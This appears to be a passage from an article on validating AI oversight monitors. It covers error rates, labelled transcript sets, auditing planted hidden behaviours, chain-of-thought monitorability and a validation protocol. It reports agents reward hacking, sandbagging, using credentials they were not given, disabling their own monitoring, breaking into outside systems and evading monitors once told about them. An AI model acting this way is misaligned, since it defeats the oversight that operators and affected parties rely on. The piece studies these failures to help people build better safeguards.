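A more sensitive monitor would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct, since even perfect sensitivity would add only five correct flags. Raising specificity to 99.99% would cut false flags to about 100, so nearly half of all flags would be correct.

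A second monitor can also check the first one's flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones will remain, but the number of false ones rises to about 5,000 if it repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms. OpenAI uses a layered system like this, in which the first layer is meant to catch more than the second, so its reliability depends on how often both layers flag the same harmless transcript.

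### Is it misbehaviour?

Reviewers who check the flags have a lot to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests, many of them dozens of pages long. At 20 minutes each, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to read them.

Reviewers may disagree even after reading every word. In one of OpenAI's examples of level 3 behaviour, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The agent took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The user had not clearly allowed this. One reviewer might consider it a serious breach, while another might think a busy engineer would do the same.

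How much misbehaviour a developer finds therefore depends heavily on the level at which it starts counting. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks with Astra, the monitor put about 7,400 of them at level 1 or 2, often for faults such as overstated confidence, and 34 at level 3 or above.

Intent is even harder to label. *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts from METR, which tests AI models, includes one in which an agent gave up on a task after using half its budget. Other models and people had shown that the task was possible. The agent may have been sandbagging, or it may have run out of ideas. METR warns that agents can have benign reasons for doing things that fit its labels.

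Even a test that seems to have clear answers can be flawed. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor had to detect whether an agent had asked for the user's consent before an important action. OpenAI's staff read the cases in which a reasoning-only monitor seemed to have missed a violation by Astra, and found that most came from flaws in the test. Sometimes the monitor and the program that supplied the reference answers differed on which file operation needed consent. In other cases, the user had given approval in a message that the monitor couldn't see.

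### Telling an agent to misbehave

MALT is one of the few public collections with enough labels to test a monitor. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks.

| Kind of transcript | Number | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples of behaviour of interest | 171 | Searches, followed by human review |
| Prompted misbehaviour | 1,505 | Instructions to the agent, followed by human review |
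| Harmless | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No sign of misbehaviour, but no full review |

METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the last row are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural examples. If testers used these labels, a flawless monitor would seem to raise false alarms on 6% of harmless transcripts. METR reports its results only for transcripts that people had reviewed.

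The main natural behaviour was reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), with 103 examples. Most of the sandbagging examples were planted. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work without getting caught.

METR's researchers thought they could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, their best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In the example with a million transcripts, it would produce about 50,000 false flags. The collection is also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even a monitor with no false alarms on all 1,014 harmless transcripts could still have a rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags in a million.

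The monitors rated each transcript from 0 to 10 but rarely gave intermediate scores, so raising the cutoff would do little to reduce false alarms.

Planted cases can differ from natural ones in ways that make them easier to catch. Many of the prompted agents wrote in their reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task. METR had another model remove these remarks, and put every reasoning trace through the same process so that signs of editing would not reveal which agents had been prompted. A check of 100 transcripts found no wrong edits. But METR says the prompted cases are often obvious, and its results may overstate how well monitors would do against a subtler agent.

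The natural cases have their own bias. METR found many of them through suspiciously high or low scores and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack". An agent that cheated quietly and got a believable score was less likely to be collected. This is verification bias again, so the 87% for reward hacking could also be too high. METR's staff did find, by other means, a few obvious cases that their monitors had missed. In one transcript, an agent had tampered with the clock that timed its program, but the monitor gave it a 0, with an explanation that no cheating had occurred.

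Ideally, testers would measure a monitor's sensitivity on natural and planted cases of the same behaviour and compare the two. METR couldn't do this properly because it found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and telling models to cheat for a better score "did not work very well".

### Hidden flaws for auditors to find

Testers can also plant a flaw in the model itself and ask an auditor to find it. An auditor questions a model, whereas a monitor watches it work, but testing either one requires cases with known answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden flaws, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country.

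The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of these models readily admitted their flaws when asked, but a model that was really hiding something might not. So the researchers trained them not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confessions.

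The auditor was another AI agent, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A language model decided whether any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best extra tool, which produces many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

But the improvement came mainly from the models that had learned from documents. On those, the auditor with the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when they had also received the stronger training against confession. A test that planted every flaw with documents would therefore have overstated the auditor's overall ability.

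Averages also hid large differences between behaviours. One tool gave the auditor transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios. With it, the auditor's success at detecting models that deferred too readily to users rose from 17 of 64 attempts to 41, but its success at detecting an animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found a similar problem with the earlier method they tried to improve on. Its developers had trained it on a bank of models with planted behaviours. On the seven hidden behaviours in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, its success ranged from nearly 100% to zero. Where it failed, more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model didn't have.

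Both studies compare only planted flaws, so they can't show how well an auditor would find a flaw that arose by accident. But if success depends this much on the planting method, a single success rate is poor evidence about natural flaws. Failure is more informative, because an auditor that misses an obvious planted flaw will probably miss a subtle natural one. Anthropic is similarly cautious about the failures it produced in constructed scenarios, which it calls "early warning signs" and says are not real-world incidents.

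### How much does the reasoning give away?

A monitor's success depends partly on the agent it is watching. Researchers use "monitorability" for how well a monitor can work out what a model did from what it wrote and did. OpenAI measures this with a set of tests that its researchers introduced in December 2025 and has since extended. The tests ask a monitor three kinds of question:

- Did a change that the tester made, such as adding a hint, influence the model's answer?
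- Which steps did the model take to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions?
- Does the model's work have some property that the tester can measure separately, such as cheating on a coding task?

The questions about hints show how an answer can be known for a batch but not for each case. Suppose a model chooses answer B in 20 of 100 attempts without a hint, and in 70 of 100 attempts with a hint that points to B. If the hint never pushes the model away from B, it accounts for about 50 of the 70 choices. The model would have chosen B anyway in the other 20, but nobody can tell which of the 70 those are.

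OpenAI multiplies sensitivity by specificity to get a score called g-mean², the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. The monitor that read a million transcripts would score 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, even though more than 99% of its flags were false. A high score therefore does not mean that a company could act on every flag.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a method that needs fewer resources. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers tested the model's ratings on reasoning they had deliberately degraded, another use of planted cases. They describe the method as a complement to tests with models trying to evade a monitor.

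A model's reasoning can be clear and complete without revealing what influenced its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a planted opinion from the patient shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that opinion.

### A ball doesn't know about the camera

Unlike a ball, an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, or write less revealing reasoning if it knows a monitor will read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, called the second possibility an obvious concern and recommended testing whether models could hide their reasoning on purpose.

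Training can have a similar effect without the agent recognising anything. Suppose an agent misbehaves 100 times and its monitor flags 90 of the cases. The developer then trains the agent to avoid flags, and the number of flags falls to nine. The agent may now misbehave only ten times, with the monitor still catching 90%, or it may misbehave 90 times, with the monitor catching 10%. The developer can tell which has happened only with other evidence, such as cases that people have labelled without the monitor.

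There is plenty of evidence that recent models suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Astra before its release, and OpenAI published the results. In 41% of samples at one of the higher effort settings and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. These figures count only the suspicions Astra wrote down. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved.

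More realistic tests help. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI started from real work by its employees and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue from the same point. When another model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. In the original work, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

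Suspicion can also make an agent behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had worked out that they were, the test exaggerates the danger. But the institute points out that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

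Researchers can avoid the problem by studying ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an analysis of 8,600 real coding transcripts, chosen partly because the agents were not being tested. But nobody planted misbehaviour in these transcripts, so researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as misbehaviour.

### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported that a monitor could learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's, even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. The main reason was that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. Full-context monitors also did worse with Astra in most comparisons.

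METR had found that monitors performed fairly well when it rewrote agents' reasoning to make it harder to understand. But METR mostly changed how the reasoning was expressed, which left much of the evidence in place.

Action-only monitors did better with Astra than with Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, Astra's violations were easier to detect because it hid them less well. In another, most of the difference came from two cases the monitor had missed with Sol. A few improvements seemed real, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hints that had influenced them.

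Two other changes could make future monitoring harder. Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters, succeeding 60.9% of the time compared with 16.1% for reasoning of similar length. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes half the time. The equivalent figure for Sol was under four minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

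OpenAI also told the models to misbehave and avoid detection. The results depended on the kind of misbehaviour:

- When Astra attacked a computer service that was off limits, a full-context monitor caught every successful attack. A reasoning-only monitor also caught them all at first, but caught substantially fewer once OpenAI had told Astra about the monitor.
- When Astra deliberately gave wrong answers in a multiple-choice exam and tried to hide this, a reasoning-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of them, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's own monitoring system caught almost none from either model, even with the full transcripts.

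The attack was obvious from the agent's actions, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag in secret. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the long reasoning that harder tasks require.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. They are better evidence of what Astra can do than of how often it would try. The test with the off-limits service is a partial exception. OpenAI told Astra to attack, but in one version it mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it.

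The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that Astra's design did not cause its greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that one part of that design alarmed outside experts: the "looped" transformer, which can do more computation before the model writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

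### Half as many flags

OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests suggested that the model misbehaves less than Sol. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for Sol, a fall of 53%. With counts of this size, the true fall in the flag rate is probably between 30% and 70%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%.

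But the monitor judged the models by their reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, Sol had about 81 cases. If it caught 70% of Astra's, Astra had about 49, which is 40% fewer than Sol instead of 53% fewer. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor caught only 42% of Astra's cases.

False alarms would distort the comparison in the other direction. If the monitor wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 harmless tasks, each model would have about 16 false flags, leaving 18 correct flags for Astra and 57 for Sol. The true fall would then be 68%, if the monitor caught the same share of real cases for both models.

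Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which agents working on very difficult hacking tasks could take an off-limits shortcut. At the highest effort setting, Sol made a serious attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Such attempts are visible in an agent's actions, so terse reasoning would not have hidden them. OpenAI calls this limited evidence about other tasks because the test used only two planted services.

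Reviewers could find the false alarms by reading all 107 flags. To compare how often the monitor misses violations by each model, they would need to estimate its sensitivity for each one separately, as Fiedler did for judges of exam answers. They could do this with planted violations, but they would need a set produced by Astra, because a monitor that catches violations in Sol's fuller reasoning may miss them in Astra's.

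## A validation protocol for AI monitors

Suppose a company lets AI agents repair its software and uses a monitor to read their transcripts and flag agents that act outside their permissions. A flag can pause the agent. Before relying on the monitor, the company needs to know how many violations it misses and how many harmless runs it interrupts. This table lists nine steps for measuring both, each with a counterpart in sport.

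| Step | Sporting counterpart | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the violation | Football's rule on where the arm begins | Nobody can list every permission in advance |
| 2. Choose a reference standard and measure its error | High-speed video of the bounce | No instrument records what a user meant to allow |
| 3. Test near the boundary | Balls fired close to the line | No scale in millimetres separates allowed from forbidden |
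| 4. Run in shadow | A tournament where officials ignore the system's calls | Ignoring a correct flag can let serious harm continue |
| 5. Go live with a backup | Line judges behind the machine | People can't read every transcript as the agents work |
| 6. Audit unflagged cases | Audits of recorded matches | Violations are so rare that a random sample may contain none |
| 7. Log faults | The review official's log | The agent may be able to cause the fault |
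| 8. Retest after changes | Retests after a supplier moves the cameras | The agents change as well as the monitor |
| 9. Allow appeals | Players' challenges | The victim of a missed violation may not know about it |

### What counts as a violation

Some limits are easy to write down, such as a ban on opening customers' records, but most disputes will be about actions the user never mentioned. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine coding instructions as permission, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

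A broad definition doesn't settle such cases. Three US government agencies published voluntary practices for AI developers that month. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the practices define a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. Two careful reviewers could disagree about which actions are significant.

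The company should therefore write a rule for each common kind of doubtful case. Suppose an agent fixing a failing test finds a password in an old configuration file and uses it to read a log. The rule might be that using any password the task didn't supply is a violation. This is cruder than asking whether the user would have minded, but reviewers can apply it consistently. To check that the rule is sensible, the company could show users some of these runs, without the monitor's verdict, and ask whether they would have allowed the agent to use the password. If users are split, reviewers should be able to record a case as doubtful.

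### Reviewers make mistakes too

For most violations, the best reference standard is probably the judgement of two people who read the transcript separately, without seeing the monitor's verdict, with a third person settling their disagreements. These reviewers also need records that the agent can't edit, because its own account of its work may be false. In guidelines it published on 29 September, OpenAI recommended write-once storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

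Testers can measure the reviewers' errors by planting violations in their queue. They should look at which ones the reviewers miss, as well as how many. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that reviewers may miss a failure because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise it, and that further review helps only with the first kind of miss.

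For example, if neither reviewer understands cloud storage permissions, both will miss violations that involve those permissions, and so will a third reviewer with the same training. The company then needs a reviewer with different expertise.

### How many planted cases?

Testers can create cases near the boundary between allowed and unauthorized actions by taking a real run and making two versions that differ only in what the user allowed. In the first, the user asks the agent to delete some old backups, and in the second, the user only asks for a list of them. The agent deletes the backups in both, and the monitor should flag only the second. With both versions in the test, a monitor can't do well by flagging every deletion.

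If the monitor's true sensitivity is *s* and the planted violations are independent, its chance of catching all *n* of them is *s*ⁿ. At a sensitivity of 95%, the chance of catching all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A monitor with 95% sensitivity or less would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20. If the monitor does catch them all, the tester can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the monitor's sensitivity is above 95%. Showing that it is above 99% at the same confidence level requires 299 planted violations with no misses.

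The tester can also allow a few misses in a larger test:

| Misses allowed | Cases needed for sensitivity above 95% | Cases needed for sensitivity above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

A good monitor is more likely to pass the larger tests. One with 98% sensitivity has a 30% chance of catching all 59 violations, but a 55% chance of missing at most two of 124.

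The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 59 cases, sees one miss and continues to 93 gives the monitor a second chance to pass. A monitor with exactly 95% sensitivity would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the tester makes 59 cases by changing the file names in six basic scenarios, and the monitor catches either every version of a scenario or none. The test then has only six independent cases, and catching them all shows only that sensitivity is above 61%.

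Even a perfect score on 299 independent cases applies only to violations like the planted ones. The calculation treats the planted cases as a random sample of the violations it describes, but testers can plant only what they have thought of. Suppose that four in five real violations resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be 82%, and testers could not discover this by adding more cases from the same source.

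Real incidents can suggest new test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running agent that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It also recommends that tests match the mix and length of real runs. This is good advice, because a monitor that does well on ten-minute tasks may lose track of an agent that works for two days.

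Replaying a real incident is more realistic still, but it usually provides only one case. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the replay, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By the arithmetic above, one success in one trial shows only that sensitivity is above 5%. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay did not test the monitors on an unfamiliar one. No independent validation of the replay has appeared, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

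### From a shadow test to live use

In a shadow test, the monitor reads real runs but can't pause them. This is a good way to measure false alarms, because invented harmless runs tend to be tidier than real ones. If the monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it flags no more than about one harmless run in 1,000.

An AI company testing a new monitor should keep relying on the existing one during the trial, but somebody should also watch the new monitor's most serious flags. When officials ignore a correct call in a line-calling trial, a player loses a point at most, whereas an AI company can't ignore a correct flag on an agent that is copying its customers' data. When the two monitors disagree, people have to read the transcript to find out which was right. They should also read some of the runs on which the monitors agree, since both may have missed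 the same thing.

Once the new monitor is live, the company needs a backup that works even when the monitor misses something. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments called sandboxes and a policy of training OpenAI's most advanced models without live internet access. A sandbox limits what an agent can do whether or not anyone notices a problem.

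Once a monitor goes live, its coverage matters as well as its accuracy. The July incident began in tests where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, as Diario TI reports, so the monitors' accuracy made no difference. If a monitor catches 95% of violations where it is running, but 10% of all violations happen where it isn't, it catches about 86% overall. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. Its system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

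### Looking for violations the monitor missed

Reading only the flagged runs introduces verification bias, so a company should also check a random sample of the unflagged runs. Random sampling works much less well for rare violations than for line calls.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a million runs contain 100 serious violations and the monitor catches 95. People then read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find no violations. They can be 95% confident that no more than about one unflagged run in 1,000 is a violation. At that rate, the monitor could have missed nearly 1,000 violations and caught only about 9% of the total. Even if people read about 50,000 unflagged runs, or 5% of them, there would be a 77% chance that they found none of the five violations the monitor missed.

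Limits on what agents can reach make the audit more useful. Suppose only 20,000 of the million runs gave an agent access to anything off limits, so all the serious violations must be among them. If people read 1,500 of the unflagged runs in this group and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the monitor missed no more than about 40. Since it caught 95, that would put its sensitivity at 70% or higher. But the company must be sure that the other 980,000 runs gave no such access. If an agent had broken out of its sandbox in one of them, the calculation would no longer hold.

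OpenAI's first layer of monitoring looks for worrying patterns inside the model as it works, and an AI reviewer checks a random 5% of the activity this layer passes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. This should reveal violations that the first layer misses and the reviewer catches. People also need to read some of what the reviewer passes, to look for violations that both layers miss.

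The monitor's errors also matter when a company uses the monitor's flags to decide whether an agent is safe enough to release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, devised a test for this. The company chooses a maximum failure rate, and people label a small random sample to estimate the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction then gives the share of tasks the monitor would flag if the agent failed at exactly the maximum rate. The agent passes only if the monitor flags a smaller share of its tasks, by a margin that allows for chance in both the labelled sample and the sample of the agent's tasks.

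For example, suppose an agent may break the rules on at most 5% of a set of difficult tasks, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor would flag 2.6% of tasks for an agent at that maximum. A company that ignored the monitor's errors and accepted any flag rate below 5% could pass an agent that broke the rules on nearly 10% of tasks. If the monitor judges 10,000 tasks and people label 2,000, of which 100 are violations, the margin is about half a percentage point, and the agent passes if the monitor flags fewer than 2.1% of its tasks.

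Those 2,000 labels alone would give a slightly more precise test, because this monitor is so weak. Feng and colleagues calculate how good a judge has to be before using it improves on the human labels alone. Their method also needs enough violations in the random sample to measure sensitivity, so it suits difficult test tasks better than ordinary use.

### Faults, changes and appeals

The fault log should record every time the monitor was off, ran late, couldn't read a transcript or raised an alert that nobody received. As at Villa Park, the absence of an alert could mean either that nothing happened or that the system failed, so the company should also send a planted violation through the whole system every day and check that a person receives the alert.

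Agents may cause some monitoring failures deliberately. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Testers should therefore attack the monitor themselves, as well as watching for failures that arise on their own.

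A log of incidents alone can't give an error rate. OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour in September, and an incident can qualify without causing harm or being part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The company warned that its first six reports did not show how often such behaviour happens. To show that, a log also needs to record how many runs the monitor watched and how thoroughly people checked the runs with no reported incident.

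As with LLM judges, the company can test a changed monitor on the old labelled transcripts, but if the agent changes, the company needs new labelled transcripts. Old test scenarios may also stop working. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

OpenAI's monitor has 11 categories of misbehaviour, so testing each one with 59 cases would take 649 planted violations for every new agent. To be 95% confident about all 11 categories at once, the tester would need 106 cases for each, or 1,166 in total.

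Users should be able to appeal when the monitor interrupts harmless work. Whoever hears the appeal should read the transcript and the logs, not just the monitor's summary. Appeals help the company find false alarms, but a user who is happy with the result has no reason to report an agent that broke into somebody else's system to get it.

The owner of an affected system might notice misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them publicly, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company running the monitor should therefore also accept complaints from outsiders and search its transcripts when it receives one. Each confirmed complaint about a run that the monitor passed gives the company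 a missed case to learn from.

### Who decides a doubtful case?

A monitor could abstain when its confidence is low, much as cricket leaves the closest decisions to the umpire. But the umpire saw the ball, and usually nobody was watching the agent, so somebody has to review the case from scratch. The company also has to decide what the agent does in the meantime.

Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI expects staff to pause an agent's activity if an alert suggests that the agent has broken a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

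Whether this is sensible depends on how much harm violations and needless pauses do. In the earlier example with a million transcripts, only one flag in 106 was correct. Pausing at every flag would still be worthwhile if letting a violation continue did more than 105 times as much harm as a needless pause. The theft of a customer database could plausibly be that harmful, but an overconfident summary probably would not be.

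The delays add up as well. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of identifying a concern, and in October it was moving towards checking some activity at least every 30 minutes. If the check, the alert and the decision each took the full half hour, an agent could keep working for 90 minutes after a violation. OpenAI responded much faster in September, when a model reached the internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A test should measure the total delay as well as sensitivity, because a correct flag may come too late to prevent anything.

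Sending doubtful cases to a person may not be enough. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include people only as a formality and aren't designed to act on their judgement. They also argue that watching a language model's code changes in real time isn't meaningful oversight, since even the developers often don't understand the effects. A reviewer with 200 alerts and ten minutes for each may approve whatever the monitor suggests. Doubtful cases should go to somebody with enough time and expertise to understand them, and with the authority to keep the agent paused.

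*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and Bridgers, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of how people and AI can share this kind of work, treats human oversight as critical to keeping AI models safe. It proposes complementarity as a goal, meaning that people and AI should do better together than either would alone.

Dividing the cases could achieve this. Suppose the monitor is confident about 900 of 1,000 test cases and unsure about the other 100.

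| | Correct on 900 confident cases | Correct on 100 unsure cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 891 | 60 | 951 |
| People alone | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Monitor on confident cases, people on unsure ones | 891 | 80 | 971 |

The monitor and human reviewers together are more accurate than either alone, even though people are less accurate than the monitor overall. This works only if the monitor's confidence is low on the cases it tends to get wrong, which the company can check with its labelled cases. If the monitor gives wrong verdicts with high confidence on a new kind of violation, those cases will never reach a reviewer. Reviewers should also record their own verdict before they see the monitor's, or they may copy its mistakes.

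The company should report how often the monitor abstains. Otherwise, a monitor could achieve perfect accuracy by refusing to judge anything difficult.

### Should companies publish the error rates?

OpenAI said that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside the companies can examine, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. That is a good argument for publishing more. Customers also need to know what a monitor misses before they give an agent their passwords.

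The objection is that the agents, and anyone who wants to misuse them, might also read the results. The risk is real, since one of OpenAI's monitors caught substantially fewer of Astra's attacks after the company told Astra about the monitor.

How much publication helps an agent evade the monitor depends on what the company publishes. An agent would learn a lot from transcripts of violations the monitor missed, but very little from knowing that it catches 90% of them. The company could publish the rates, the sample sizes and a broad description of the cases, but keep the planted cases private and withhold details of specific weaknesses until it has fixed them.

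Whether to publish detection rates for each kind of misbehaviour is a harder decision, because an agent can learn from them where the monitor is weakest. OpenAI published such a figure when it reported that one monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. Publishing it seems right, because anyone who relied on that monitor to detect sandbagging needed to know how poorly it worked. Having to publish such figures also gives a company a good reason to improve its monitor.

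Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they need some freedom to report what they see. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent. An evaluator could at least say how many findings a company removed and how serious they were, without describing them.

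Publishing a monitor's error rates lets people judge how far to trust it, which is a better reason to publish them than building trust. Publishing may or may not build trust, and tennis players came to trust Hawk-Eye without ever seeing how its errors were distributed.

### Are tests enough for a subject that adapts?

Every step so far measures the monitor's performance on existing agents, but a later agent might recognise the tests or learn to avoid the flags. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running agent but rejected catching escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution, arguing that the models will keep getting better at escaping. On this view, a company that fixes each failure as it appears may only be hiding the underlying problem.

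A test can be useful for comparing models even when its failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in real use. OpenAI studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about what a test is designed to detect. Models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, the opposite of what most people would expect. But models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use.

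A safety case adds an argument to the test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

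For the coding agents, the company might claim that no agent will do serious damage outside its permission. It would then have to defend each step of the argument:

- The monitor covers every run in which an agent could do serious damage.
- It catches nearly all the planted violations, including those by agents that are trying to avoid it.
- Agents can't tell the planted cases from real work.
- People act on alerts before the damage becomes serious.
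- The sandbox contains most of what the monitor misses.

Writing down the safety case exposes assumptions that a test score can hide. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of violations and the sandbox fails to contain 1%. If those failures are independent, one violation in 2,000 gets past both. But an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the violations that escape the sandbox, one in 200 gets past both, ten times as many. The company should state in the safety case whether it assumes the failures are independent, and why.

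A well-written argument can make weak evidence look better than it is, so a safety case can't replace the tests. The safety case should include the error rates and the conditions that would make it invalid, such as a new agent whose output mentions being tested far more often in planted cases than in real ones. The company would then have to stop relying on the old results, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

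### What companies and laws require

In late September 2026 OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines recommend a live monitor with high recall (also called sensitivity) and alerts that can pause a run automatically. They cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, not the use of finished models.

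By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company evaluates its safeguards as well as its models at each stage, and measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This comes closest, of the arrangements described here, to requiring evidence about monitor error. But OpenAI sets its own requirement and decides whether the evidence is good enough.

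The vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found during their visit are outside evidence that agents could get past the monitor, but they don't show how often agents do. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. A return visit with a few hundred new planted cases would provide better evidence about the current system.

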